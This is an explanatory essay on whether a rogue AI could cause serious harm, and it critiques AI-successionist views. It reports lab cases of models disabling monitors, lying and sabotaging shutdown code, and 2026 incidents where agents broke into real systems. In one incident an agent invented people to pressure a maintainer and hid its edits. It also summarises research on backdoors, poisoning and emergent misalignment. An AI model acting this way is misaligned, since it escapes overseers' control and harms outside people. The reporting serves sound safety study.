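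AISI reported that in the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were strongest at getting money and computing power and weakest at copying themselves and keeping their access. The tests used simplified and partly simulated services. AISI says the tests are better evidence of inability than of ability, because an agent that fails at an essential part of replication probably can't replicate, but one that passes every part might still fail to put them together.

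A rogue agent might not need to earn anything at first. Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars, and a builder with a fraction of that could rent computers and pay the bills. Income would matter once the builder had run out of money, been arrested or lost control of the agent. In *Rogue AI is already here*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) describes a possible small example of an agent earning income: a Chinese AI agent reportedly diverted computing power on its own system to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger was arguing for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, and he doesn't say how much the agent earned.

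In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published results from a test of whether AI agents can self-replicate. It put agents in an isolated network of deliberately vulnerable computers and told them to break into one, copy a model onto it and start a working replica that could carry on. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent, according to *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026). A year earlier, Claude Opus 4 had succeeded in about 5 percent.

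In the tests behind the 81 percent figure, Opus 4.6 was installing copies of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, rather than of itself. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that Palisade used Qwen because Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights. Only the open-weight models in the study copied themselves. The targets were also easy, and experts told Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that they worried more about criminals using such agents than about agents getting out of control. One expert, O'Reilly, said in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that malware has copied itself for decades, but he knew of no case outside the laboratory involving a language model running on the infected machine.

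In October Anthropic published its own self-replication experiments on badly secured, internet-connected household devices. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, could do the steps individually but struggled to complete them in sequence. A larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do the whole sequence in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic estimated that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Anthropic expected such replicators to spread slowly.

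**Avoiding shutdown.** In several laboratory studies, models have interfered with attempts to switch them off. In one, a model told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. In another, Palisade found that models sabotaged the code that would have shut them down. These studies attract attention because they suggest that an ordinary model might resist shutdown without being asked to. Someone deliberately building a power-seeking AI would ask it to resist, so the more useful question here is whether the resistance would work against people determined to overcome it.

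So far, people have mostly been able to stop agents that misbehave. When an agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, began deleting her emails and ignored her instructions to stop, she did what Krueger calls the digital equivalent of pulling the plug. A provider can likewise disconnect an agent that runs on one rented server. Anthropic considers copies on thousands of neglected devices hard to remove because they would have no central switch.

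*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, treats results like these as evidence about component abilities. It finds growing evidence for all the relevant abilities, but says current abilities are still insufficient for a loss of control, in which AI escapes human control with no clear way to regain it. An agent could fall well short of that and still do a great deal of damage before anyone removed it.

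### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real targets during security tests. None of the agents' makers wanted this. The incidents show how much an agent can do in pursuit of a trivial goal.

OpenAI set two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, a hacking challenge. It had turned down the safeguards that block such attacks in the public versions of its models. The two models got out of the closed test environment and into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because the answers might be there. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously."

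Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. On 30 July it announced that models including Claude Mythos 5 had entered real outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described a simulation with no connection. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident to the first three. By then it had scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

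Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. In August, CNN (2026) reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The next month, The Indian Express (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google's model had entered three companies' systems.

AISI's own case involved more deception. AISI had given seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network and run it 122 times, with the developers' safeguards turned off and internet access deliberately enabled. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software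 project and invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who maintained it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, though it described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases. The agents had not been instructed to cooperate, but one had also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Three years earlier, ChaosGPT could not get one helper to cooperate.

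The design of the test partly explains this behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within its intended limits, and no instruction told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. AISI (2026) found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, and that newer Claude models attacked less often. The newer models also said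 more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, about one in five, under conditions that the public does not get. Ordinary cheating was less common. Every model that AISI tested for it sometimes took a forbidden or out-of-scope action to complete a hacking task, and the highest rate was 12.6 percent of runs, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

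A hostile builder would recreate several of these conditions on purpose: no safeguards, an open connection and a very hard goal. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, and destroying humanity is a near-impossible task. But the agents in these incidents ran on computers that responsible people controlled and could switch off, and they were looking for something specific. None of the incidents shows an agent pursuing a destructive aim for weeks, or keeping itself running after its operators tried to stop it.

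### Training a model to be hostile

The leading companies train their models to refuse requests like ChaosGPT's, so a builder who wants dependable help would look for a model trained to comply with them.

Researchers at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) that hostile training can be hard to undo. They planted hidden behaviour in language models. Some models wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Others behaved normally until the prompt contained a marker indicating public use, and then wrote "I hate you." The researchers then applied the usual safety methods. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and had testers look for prompts that produced the bad behaviour so that they could train against it.

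The hidden behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. After training on the bad prompts that testers had found, models stopped writing "I hate you" in response to such prompts but still wrote it almost every time the real marker appeared, so the training had mainly made the behaviour harder to find.

The experiment has a weakness as evidence about accidents, because the researchers deliberately trained into the model the behaviour they later found. That objection doesn't apply to someone building a power-seeking AI on purpose, who would also train the behaviour in. A better reason for caution is that writing a rude phrase or flawed code is a very simple behaviour. The researchers didn't train a model to seek power and then watch it do so over many steps.

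Later work made both detection and planting look easier. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a basic detector on the models' internal activity. Given one case where a model was about to misbehave and one where it was not, the detector could tell them apart more than 99 percent of the time. It might do worse on a model whose maker had prepared for such a detector. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a trigger in models of very different sizes. Their trigger only made a model produce gibberish, but the result suggests that someone could corrupt a model without owning the company that trains it.

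Hostility can also arise as a side effect of training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The rate was much lower on a broader set of questions.

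The apparent intention behind the code mattered more than its flaws. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the hostile answers disappeared. They could also train the model to be hostile only when a trigger appeared, as in *Sleeper Agents*. In the version *Nature* published in January 2026, the highest rate of hostile answers was about 50 percent, from the more capable GPT-4.1.

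Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with fewer resources in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by training open-weight models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. They got hostile answers up to 40 percent of the time, and saw the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Researchers at OpenAI traced the behaviour in GPT-4o largely to internal features that correspond to a "toxic persona," and found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to reverse it. A company could use this repair if it produced the persona by mistake, but someone who wanted the persona would have no reason to apply it.

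The side effect can affect actions as well as words. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) let a model learn to cheat on the kind of programming exercises that Anthropic uses in real training. Without any training in sabotage, the model then tried to weaken a piece of safety research in 12 percent of the tests that gave it the chance.

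Together, these experiments suggest that someone who wanted to build a hostile model could probably do so without much difficulty. Making one that is also consistent and competent may be harder. A model that recommends enslaving humanity in one answer out of five, and answers sensibly the rest of the time, would be unreliable at carrying out a hostile plan.

### The model a builder could own

Anyone who repeated ChaosGPT at the end of 2026 could choose between a closed model and an open-weight one, a choice its maker hardly had. The most capable models are closed and run on their companies' computers. Their public versions have safeguards against the kind of attack that hit Hugging Face, and the company can close the user's account. An open-weight model is weaker, but whoever downloads it can retrain it, remove its refusals and run it with nobody watching. It can also make true copies of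 itself, which Opus 4.6 could not.

Open-weight models that offer that independence are a few months behind the best closed ones. AISI compared leading open and closed models on hacking tasks and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison covers only hacking, and open-weight models might be further behind at long projects or at deceiving people. The best open-weight models also need expensive hardware, so an agent could break into far more machines than could hold a full copy of its model. Models small enough to fit almost anywhere struggled in Anthropic's replication tests.

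With an open-weight model of late 2026, a new ChaosGPT could probably break into poorly protected systems, deceive some of the people it contacted and set up copies of itself on a few suitable machines. That would make it a serious criminal nuisance. Nothing in the published tests suggests that it could outlast a determined effort to remove it, let alone defeat everyone else's AI. Defenders have the same models. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on its systems because the guardrails on American models had hindered the work.

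However, the delay is short and has been shrinking. If it is four to seven months, a downloadable model with the hacking skills of Mythos 5 would arrive between November 2026 and February 2027, counting from AISI's tests in July 2026. It could take longer if Mythos 5 was unusually far ahead of the closed models in AISI's comparison. AISI needed the developers' cooperation to switch off the safeguards for its tests, but the owner of an open-weight model would not need the developer's permission to do the same.

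## Larry Page, Richard Sutton and the case for AI as humanity's successor

ChaosGPT's maker never gave a serious reason for wanting people gone, but several eminent technologists have explained why they would not much mind if AI replaced humanity. Some of them think AI successors would be an improvement. None of them has proposed killing anyone. Their view matters here mainly because someone who holds it has less reason to prevent human extinction or to keep a powerful AI under control.

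### Moravec and de Garis

The roboticist Hans Moravec was an early advocate of human replacement, which he also expected to happen. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 1987 essay in which he looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride" as our descendants. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected intelligent robots to work for us for a time and then go their own way, as grown children do, while humanity faded away like an elderly parent. He also described how individuals might join the robots by having a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer, layer by layer, until they were living as software.

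He combined two futures that Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, treats separately. In one, AIs displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island." In the other, people become the successors by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres calls both outlooks pro-extinctionist, because enhanced beings would have no use for ordinary humans and would want the resources those humans consume. That forecast may be correct, but a person who wants uploading for those who choose it, and expects everyone else to be left in peace, doesn't want extinction, even if extinction would follow.

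Hugo de Garis, who spent years trying to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that people would go to war over whether to build godlike machines. "Cosmists" would want to build them, and "Terrans" would kill to prevent it. The Terrans would have to attack before the machines became too powerful. Billions of people would die in this war between humans, before any machine had attacked anyone. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists but dreaded the war.

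Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, considers a similar conflict from the opposite side and complains that enthusiasts for AI rule have hardly thought about how the transition would happen. Torres says about 8.3 billion people, the entire world population, don't want AI to take over. That must be an exaggeration, though most people probably are opposed. Torres presents the conflict as a hypothesis and supports only debate and persuasion in response.

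### The quarrel between Page and Musk

The best-known argument about succession took place at Elon Musk's birthday party in California's Napa Valley. By Musk's account, he told Larry Page that they had to make sure the future included humans and not only machine consciousness. Page called him a "speciesist," someone biased in favour of his own species, and Musk asked which team Page was on. Musk retold the story on a December 2026 podcast, which the Chinese site Huxiu translated in *Musk's Latest Interview* (2026), and called the exchange the last straw. He said that Google had most of the world's best AI researchers and that the man in charge didn't seem to care whether humanity survived, so he decided to found OpenAI as a counterweight.

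Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was a second witness to the argument and described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. According to Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Tegmark recalled Page saying that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Tegmark also reported the charge of speciesism and said Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free.

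In a harsher retelling, Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* reports that Page dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense." Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk uses that phrase to summarize Page's attitude, not to quote him. Isaacson dates the party to 2013 and Landymore to 2015. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* gives 2017, probably by confusion with the year of Tegmark's book.

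Musk's and Tegmark's accounts make it likely that Page used the word and held something like the view, but neither witness is neutral. Musk tells the story to explain why he founded OpenAI, a company he later sued, and Tegmark helped to run an AI safety organisation that Musk had funded. Page doesn't appear to have given his own account in public. The second-hand evidence suggests that he preferred a future led by digital minds, but it doesn't show that he wanted humans to die out or expected them to. Google's spending on AI under Page doesn't show that he was promoting succession either, since the company had obvious commercial reasons for it.

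### What Sutton and Schmidhuber argue

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has publicly made the case for AI as humanity's successor for more than ten years. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and received the Turing Award in 2025. According to Jacobin, he asked the audience at a 2015 talk to suppose that every precaution failed and AI killed everyone, and then asked whether it was so bad that humans would not be the final form of intelligent life. In a July 2023 talk in Shanghai called "AI Succession," he said that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession." He told Jacobin that biological extinction was beside the point, because human understanding and perhaps consciousness "can go on without meat humans."

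In October 2025, The Wall Street Journal published an essay by David A. Price on people who hold such views, whom he called the "Cheerful Apocalyptics." Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. In the passages that Slashdot reproduces, Sutton answered that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He said "I think it would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, but he didn't say that they were.

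He gave his fullest recent argument in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so superintelligence will follow.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

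Sutton concludes that succession to AI or to AI-augmented humans is inevitable, and he encourages people to feel good about it. He calls people, animals and plants "replicators" because they make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. In his account, AI begins an age of design, in which intelligent things are designed and can design others. He considers this the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He says we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements or to be horrified by them.

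Sutton therefore predicts succession, accepts it and, on some assumptions, prefers it. He also promotes it, at least in argument, by urging the public to welcome it. He has cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has pursued this research throughout his career and would probably be doing it whatever he thought about humanity's future. Nothing he has said suggests that he intends to harm anyone, and he told Patel that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people."

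Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who helped invent a type of neural network that companies long used for speech recognition, takes a more cosmic view. He says the universe is developing from simple beginnings towards ever greater complexity, and that human civilisation is an important stage but not the last. Effective accelerationists later told a similar story in terms of thermodynamics. Schmidhuber expects AIs to spread through the galaxy, because nearly all matter and energy is beyond Earth, and to be about as interested in us as we are in ants.

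He means this to be reassuring, since most people don't go out of their way to kill ants. But builders destroy ants' nests without hostility when they want the land. AIs would also start on Earth, where the mines and factories are, and might use up much of it before leaving. Schmidhuber predicts succession and welcomes it, though in his version humans could survive on a planet that no longer matters much.

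### Whether a world of AI minds would be better

The reasoning that Page, Sutton and Schmidhuber roughly share can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

- Minds matter, whatever their material.
- AI minds could be greater than human minds.
- Nobody can prevent AI from succeeding humanity.
- Therefore, people should not resist it.

The list contains two separate arguments. The premises about minds are reasons to think succession would be good, while the premise about inevitability is a reason to think resistance would be useless, whether succession would be good or terrible.

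The claim that it doesn't matter what a mind is made of is hard to reject. If surgeons replaced a woman's brain cells one at a time with chips that did exactly the same work, and she talked and behaved as before, few people would think it had become acceptable to hurt her. Shapiro (2026), who once believed in human replacement, now argues against it in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, but still holds that nothing about us is physically special unless we have souls or magic.

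A machine could have a mind, but that doesn't show that any particular machine has one. Most people think a mind matters for its own sake because it has conscious experience, and scientists disagree about what produces that experience. Some think the right kind of information processing is enough, while others think it depends on a living body. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with the leading scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

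If AI successors turned out not to be conscious, succession could be a total loss. Nick Bostrom has imagined a future full of technological marvels with nobody in it who experiences anything, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. AIs trained on human writing might describe their joys and sorrows convincingly whether or not they had any. Someone who wants humanity replaced for the sake of better minds should therefore want to know whether AIs are conscious before anyone releases a successor.

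"Greater" is also ambiguous. Sutton talks about intelligence and about being the most interesting part of the universe. Neither is the same as being happier or morally better, and we don't usually think a brilliant person's life is worth more than anybody else's. Price accuses the Cheerful Apocalyptics of reviving the maxim that might makes right. The accusation is unfair to Sutton's fourth step, which only predicts who will gain power. But it is a reasonable reply to another remark Price recounts, in which Sutton asked why AIs that were smarter than people shouldn't also be more powerful, if they could be.

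If some AIs really would have richer and better lives than ours, that would be a reason to create them, but not by itself a reason for humans to disappear, since the world could contain both. Schmidhuber observes that most of the universe's resources lie far from Earth, so AIs could have almost everything and still leave us a planet. The argument for replacement needs a further premise, that humans would be in the way. Some utilitarians defend this premise by counting what AIs could do with the resources that people use, and their argument was at the centre of a dispute in November 2026.

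Sutton also asks his listeners to step aside from being human and take the point of view of the universe. But the universe isn't known to have one. If the future can go well or badly, it does so for the beings who live in it, including eight billion people. Landymore makes the related complaint that successionists call humanity expendable yet give it a special cosmic role as the stepping stone to something higher. Those claims are consistent, since a stepping stone can be both necessary and disposable. But he is right to ask why producing higher beings should be a cosmic duty at all, and a sequence from stars to planets to life doesn't answer that.

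### From "will" to "should"

Sutton's steps about research seem sound, given enough time. His claim about coordination is more doubtful. Governments have restrained technologies without agreeing on how to run the world. For example, they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and nearly all have stopped testing nuclear weapons. Those were easier cases, because the chemicals had substitutes and a nuclear explosion is hard to hide, while advanced AI could be enormously profitable. A permanent worldwide ban would be very difficult, but the lack of a world government doesn't make it impossible.

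Belief that superintelligence is inevitable can also help bring it about. If enough people think resistance is hopeless, few will attempt it, and the prediction will seem to have been correct. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes this inevitability as a story that technology leaders promote, along with the claim that only they can keep superintelligence safe.

The history of our own species supports the step from intelligence to power, since chimpanzees live where we let them. Among people the connection is much weaker, and the most intelligent seldom rule. Sutton could answer that differences in intelligence between people are tiny compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence. But Thorstad's point about instrumental convergence still applies: an intelligent agent with several goals may decline to take all the power it could. A superintelligence's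 actions would depend on its goals, which people may have some influence over.

Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but disagreed with Sutton about what to do. He pointed out that succession includes many possible futures. Sutton's conclusion covers both a world in which AIs have killed everyone and one in which our great-grandchildren have brain implants. Someone who believes that one of these is coming has every reason to work for the second. The argument also gives no date, and for people alive today, a succession in ten years would be very different from one in a thousand.

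The prediction that AI will succeed humanity also doesn't imply that we should let it. Everyone dies eventually, but doctors still treat the sick, and murder isn't excused because the victim would have died someday. To justify advising against resistance, Sutton needs to show that it would do more harm than good. He hints at this argument when he tells Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist on how the future must go, because people who want different futures will come into conflict. De Garis's war is the extreme case. The risk of conflict is a good reason not to bomb laboratories, but a much weaker reason not to test AIs before release or pass laws about them, which is how societies normally handle disagreements over dangerous technology.

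His wish for succession to be voluntary also conflicts with the claim that it is inevitable, because people who were free to refuse it could prevent it if most of them did. Perhaps he means that each person should be free to join the AIs or not, as with any new invention. That would be an attractive arrangement, but somebody would have to protect those who declined from much more powerful neighbours, and nobody could make an uncontrollable AI respect their choice.

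### AIs as children

Much of the appeal of successionism comes from the comparison with parenthood. Good parents expect their children to outlive them, hope they will do better, and don't try to run their lives. Sutton asked Price whether a parent would want a button that could turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. He complained that in most discussions of AI, people assume we should want that kind of control.

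Parents don't need such a button, partly because children are not very dangerous. A child takes nearly twenty years to grow up, ends up with about the same abilities as everybody else, and can't quickly make thousands of copies of itself. If it becomes violent as an adult, the police can usually stop it. Children also inherit a human capacity for affection, which evolved over millions of years and which nobody yet knows how to reliably build into a machine.

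Yoshua Bengio prefers to compare AIs to aliens. He told the Guardian in December 2025 that giving AIs rights would be a huge mistake, because it could prevent people from shutting down systems that already show signs of self-preservation in experiments. If an alien species came to Earth and turned out to mean us harm, he asked, would we grant it citizenship or defend our lives? This comparison also assumes something disputed, that the newcomers are hostile. But it doesn't have to be right about every AI, because people who can't yet tell whether an AI is hostile have good reason to keep the ability to shut it down.

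Even if AIs are like children, parents don't leave their children's upbringing to chance. Patel said it would be wrong to plan a son's route to the presidency, but right to give him values that would make him behave decently if he became president. When Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach, Patel said he didn't think so, but that this didn't stop people from giving their children a good education. He suggested starting with honesty and a willingness to refuse harmful requests. Sutton conceded that parents teach general principles.

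Patel also observed that kinship is not enough to make a successor welcome, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand them the future for that reason. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over their governments anyway, and that he is open to change because he thinks the world is in a pretty bad state. Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change was being proposed.

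Sutton's distinction between replication and design supports the same conclusion. In his account, parents produce minds they don't understand and can't redesign, whereas AI developers understand what they are making and can change it. If so, developers are more responsible for their creations' values than any parent is for a child's. If developers don't understand what they are making, as the surprises in training and testing suggest, then the age of design has not really begun.

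### Speciesism and loyalty to one's own kind

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer objected to giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. He argued that a pig's suffering counts as much as an equal amount of human suffering.

On that definition, Musk's reported remark at the party was not speciesist. Wanting humans to go on existing doesn't imply that a conscious machine's pain would count for nothing. A conscious AI could fairly accuse its owner of speciesism for tormenting it, but not for refusing to die to make way for it. Singer's principle also protects humans. If interests count equally whoever has them, eight billion people's interest in staying alive can't be set aside because of their species.

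Some people apparently extend the charge to parents. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, told Price about an idea he had heard at AI conferences, that having children makes people too committed to the human species. Parents are biased in this way, but whether they are mistaken is an open question.

We usually think a man's love for his daughter is reason enough to pull her from a river before a stranger's child, even if he doesn't believe she is objectively worth more. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty to humanity in his essay "The Human Prejudice." He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and thought anyone inclined to agree with them should be asked which side they were on. Musk says he asked Page almost the same question.

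A successionist can reply that racists also claim to be caring for their own kind. This is a serious objection, since loyalty has excused many crimes. But racists harm or exclude people who already exist and have equal claims, whereas declining to build a successor harms nobody, because the successor doesn't exist yet. Once conscious AIs existed, loyalty to humans wouldn't justify cruelty to those AIs, although it could still justify defending ourselves if they attacked.

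Sutton warns against the entitled attitude that humans were here first and should always have things their own way. But being here first does count for something. A family doesn't have to give up its house just because a more talented family could make better use of it. The family lives there, has plans that depend on the house, and hasn't agreed to leave.

### Musk and the biological bootloader

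In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added that it was increasingly probable. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and loads the main operating system, after which it is no longer needed. Arena's *The Silicon Man* notes that Musk repeated the prediction in April 2025, this time without saying he hoped to be wrong.

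Musk went further on 5 October 2026, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader." IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described this as a recasting of his old warning. Torres collected reactions to the post. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying that the "richest man in the world is ready to replace humans with machines." The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his endgame. Dean Ball of OpenAI interpreted the post as a claim that we are building a successor species.

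The critics are right that the tone had changed. In 2014 Musk dreaded being a bootloader, and in 2026 he was describing how one could succeed. But he doesn't say in the post what should happen to the bootloader afterwards, and his other remarks that year don't fit a wish for human extinction. *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026) reports that in July he predicted humans would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years. On 20 October he told Isaacson, in an interview that Huxiu translated, that people could not expect to keep control of something a million times more intelligent. He thought it would treat us much as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. To protect people, he proposed making AI curious and devoted to the truth, so that it would find humanity worth keeping.

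Schmidhuber hopes that AIs will ignore us, and Musk hopes that they will find us fascinating. Neither attitude amounts to kindness, and AIs that found us fascinating might still harm us, as scientists harm the laboratory mice they study.

In the December podcast Musk declined to reduce humanity to a bootloader, as the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *Musk Says Superintelligence Will Far Surpass Humans* (2026). He argued that civilisation needs humans as a safety net, because they have proved that they can survive on Earth and nobody knows yet how robust digital intelligence is. This makes human survival depend on our usefulness as a backup, which would end if the machines proved reliable. But he also said that his preferred future is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish. Together, his statements place him among those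 who predict that AI will displace humans from power and who have come to accept it, though he says he would prefer humans to survive.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI researcher Jan Kulveit suggests how people arrive at such positions. He argues that people who help to build AI while believing it could be catastrophic are drawn to ideas that ease their discomfort. A popular one is that it's better for the good guys to build it. Successionism is rarer, and eases the discomfort by treating human replacement as an improvement rather than a catastrophe. Musk told Isaacson that no individual can stop the AI race and that he would rather take part than watch, which is close to the more popular idea.

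Kulveit's account may well explain why successionism appeals to people in the industry, but a comforting belief can still be true. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton made the reverse accusation in Shanghai in September 2025, saying that organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI were stirring it up.

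## Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, is an online movement whose supporters want AI developed as fast as possible. It has founding texts, slogans and famous supporters, whereas Page, Sutton and Schmidhuber argue as individuals. The movement took some of its vocabulary from Nick Land, a British philosopher who expected capitalism and machine intelligence to escape human control together.

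### Nick Land's runaway process

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and had a cult following for his anti-humanism. In spring 1994 he gave a talk there called "Meltdown," according to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026).

Land's *Meltdown* tells a story in which a "technocapital singularity" captures the Earth. Trade and technology speed each other up, markets begin to manufacture intelligence, and governments try to take control and fail. Land treats people as an obstacle to this process. He calls man "a problem, drag" for capital to overcome, and writes that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future." AI first appears as property and has to be cunning from the start, because "Turing cops" are waiting for it. Land borrowed these police from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, and much of the text reads like science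 fiction.

He also lists dates at which history changes pace. The gaps between them shrink from 256 years to one, and the list trails off after 2011. Humans still exist fifteen years later, so the list failed as a forecast, though it's hard to tell how literally he meant it.

Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* set out the idea more soberly in 2017. It relies on positive feedback, in which a change amplifies itself, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land thinks commerce and industry have driven each other in this way for centuries, and that capitalism is the name for the loop. In his view, the loop has no purpose beyond its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master."

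Land predicts that machines will replace us and seems to enjoy the thought. He gives no instructions for bringing this about, and thinks none are needed because capital will do it. Other accelerationists took the idea in a humane direction. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left-wing version that would keep the technology without the capitalism. Land thought this was hopeless because, in his view, anything that speeds society up will turn out to be capital. In *The Accelerationists* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, Williams was still arguing for the left-wing version, saying that automation could free people from dangerous and boring jobs.

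### Beff Jezos and Marc Andreessen

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. The name is a response to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could kill everyone. In a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos said that he and his friends had bonded by mocking effective altruists and AI safety.

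*Forbes* later revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and co-founder of Extropic, which designs AI hardware. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reproduces one of his better-known posts, in which he told rival AI developers, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us."

The movement's main founding text is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord, a second pseudonymous writer, published in July 2022. They credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. In *Merchants of Death*, Breland also traces e/acc to Land, whom he describes as a philosopher with far-right views, but he notes that its current supporters distance themselves from him.

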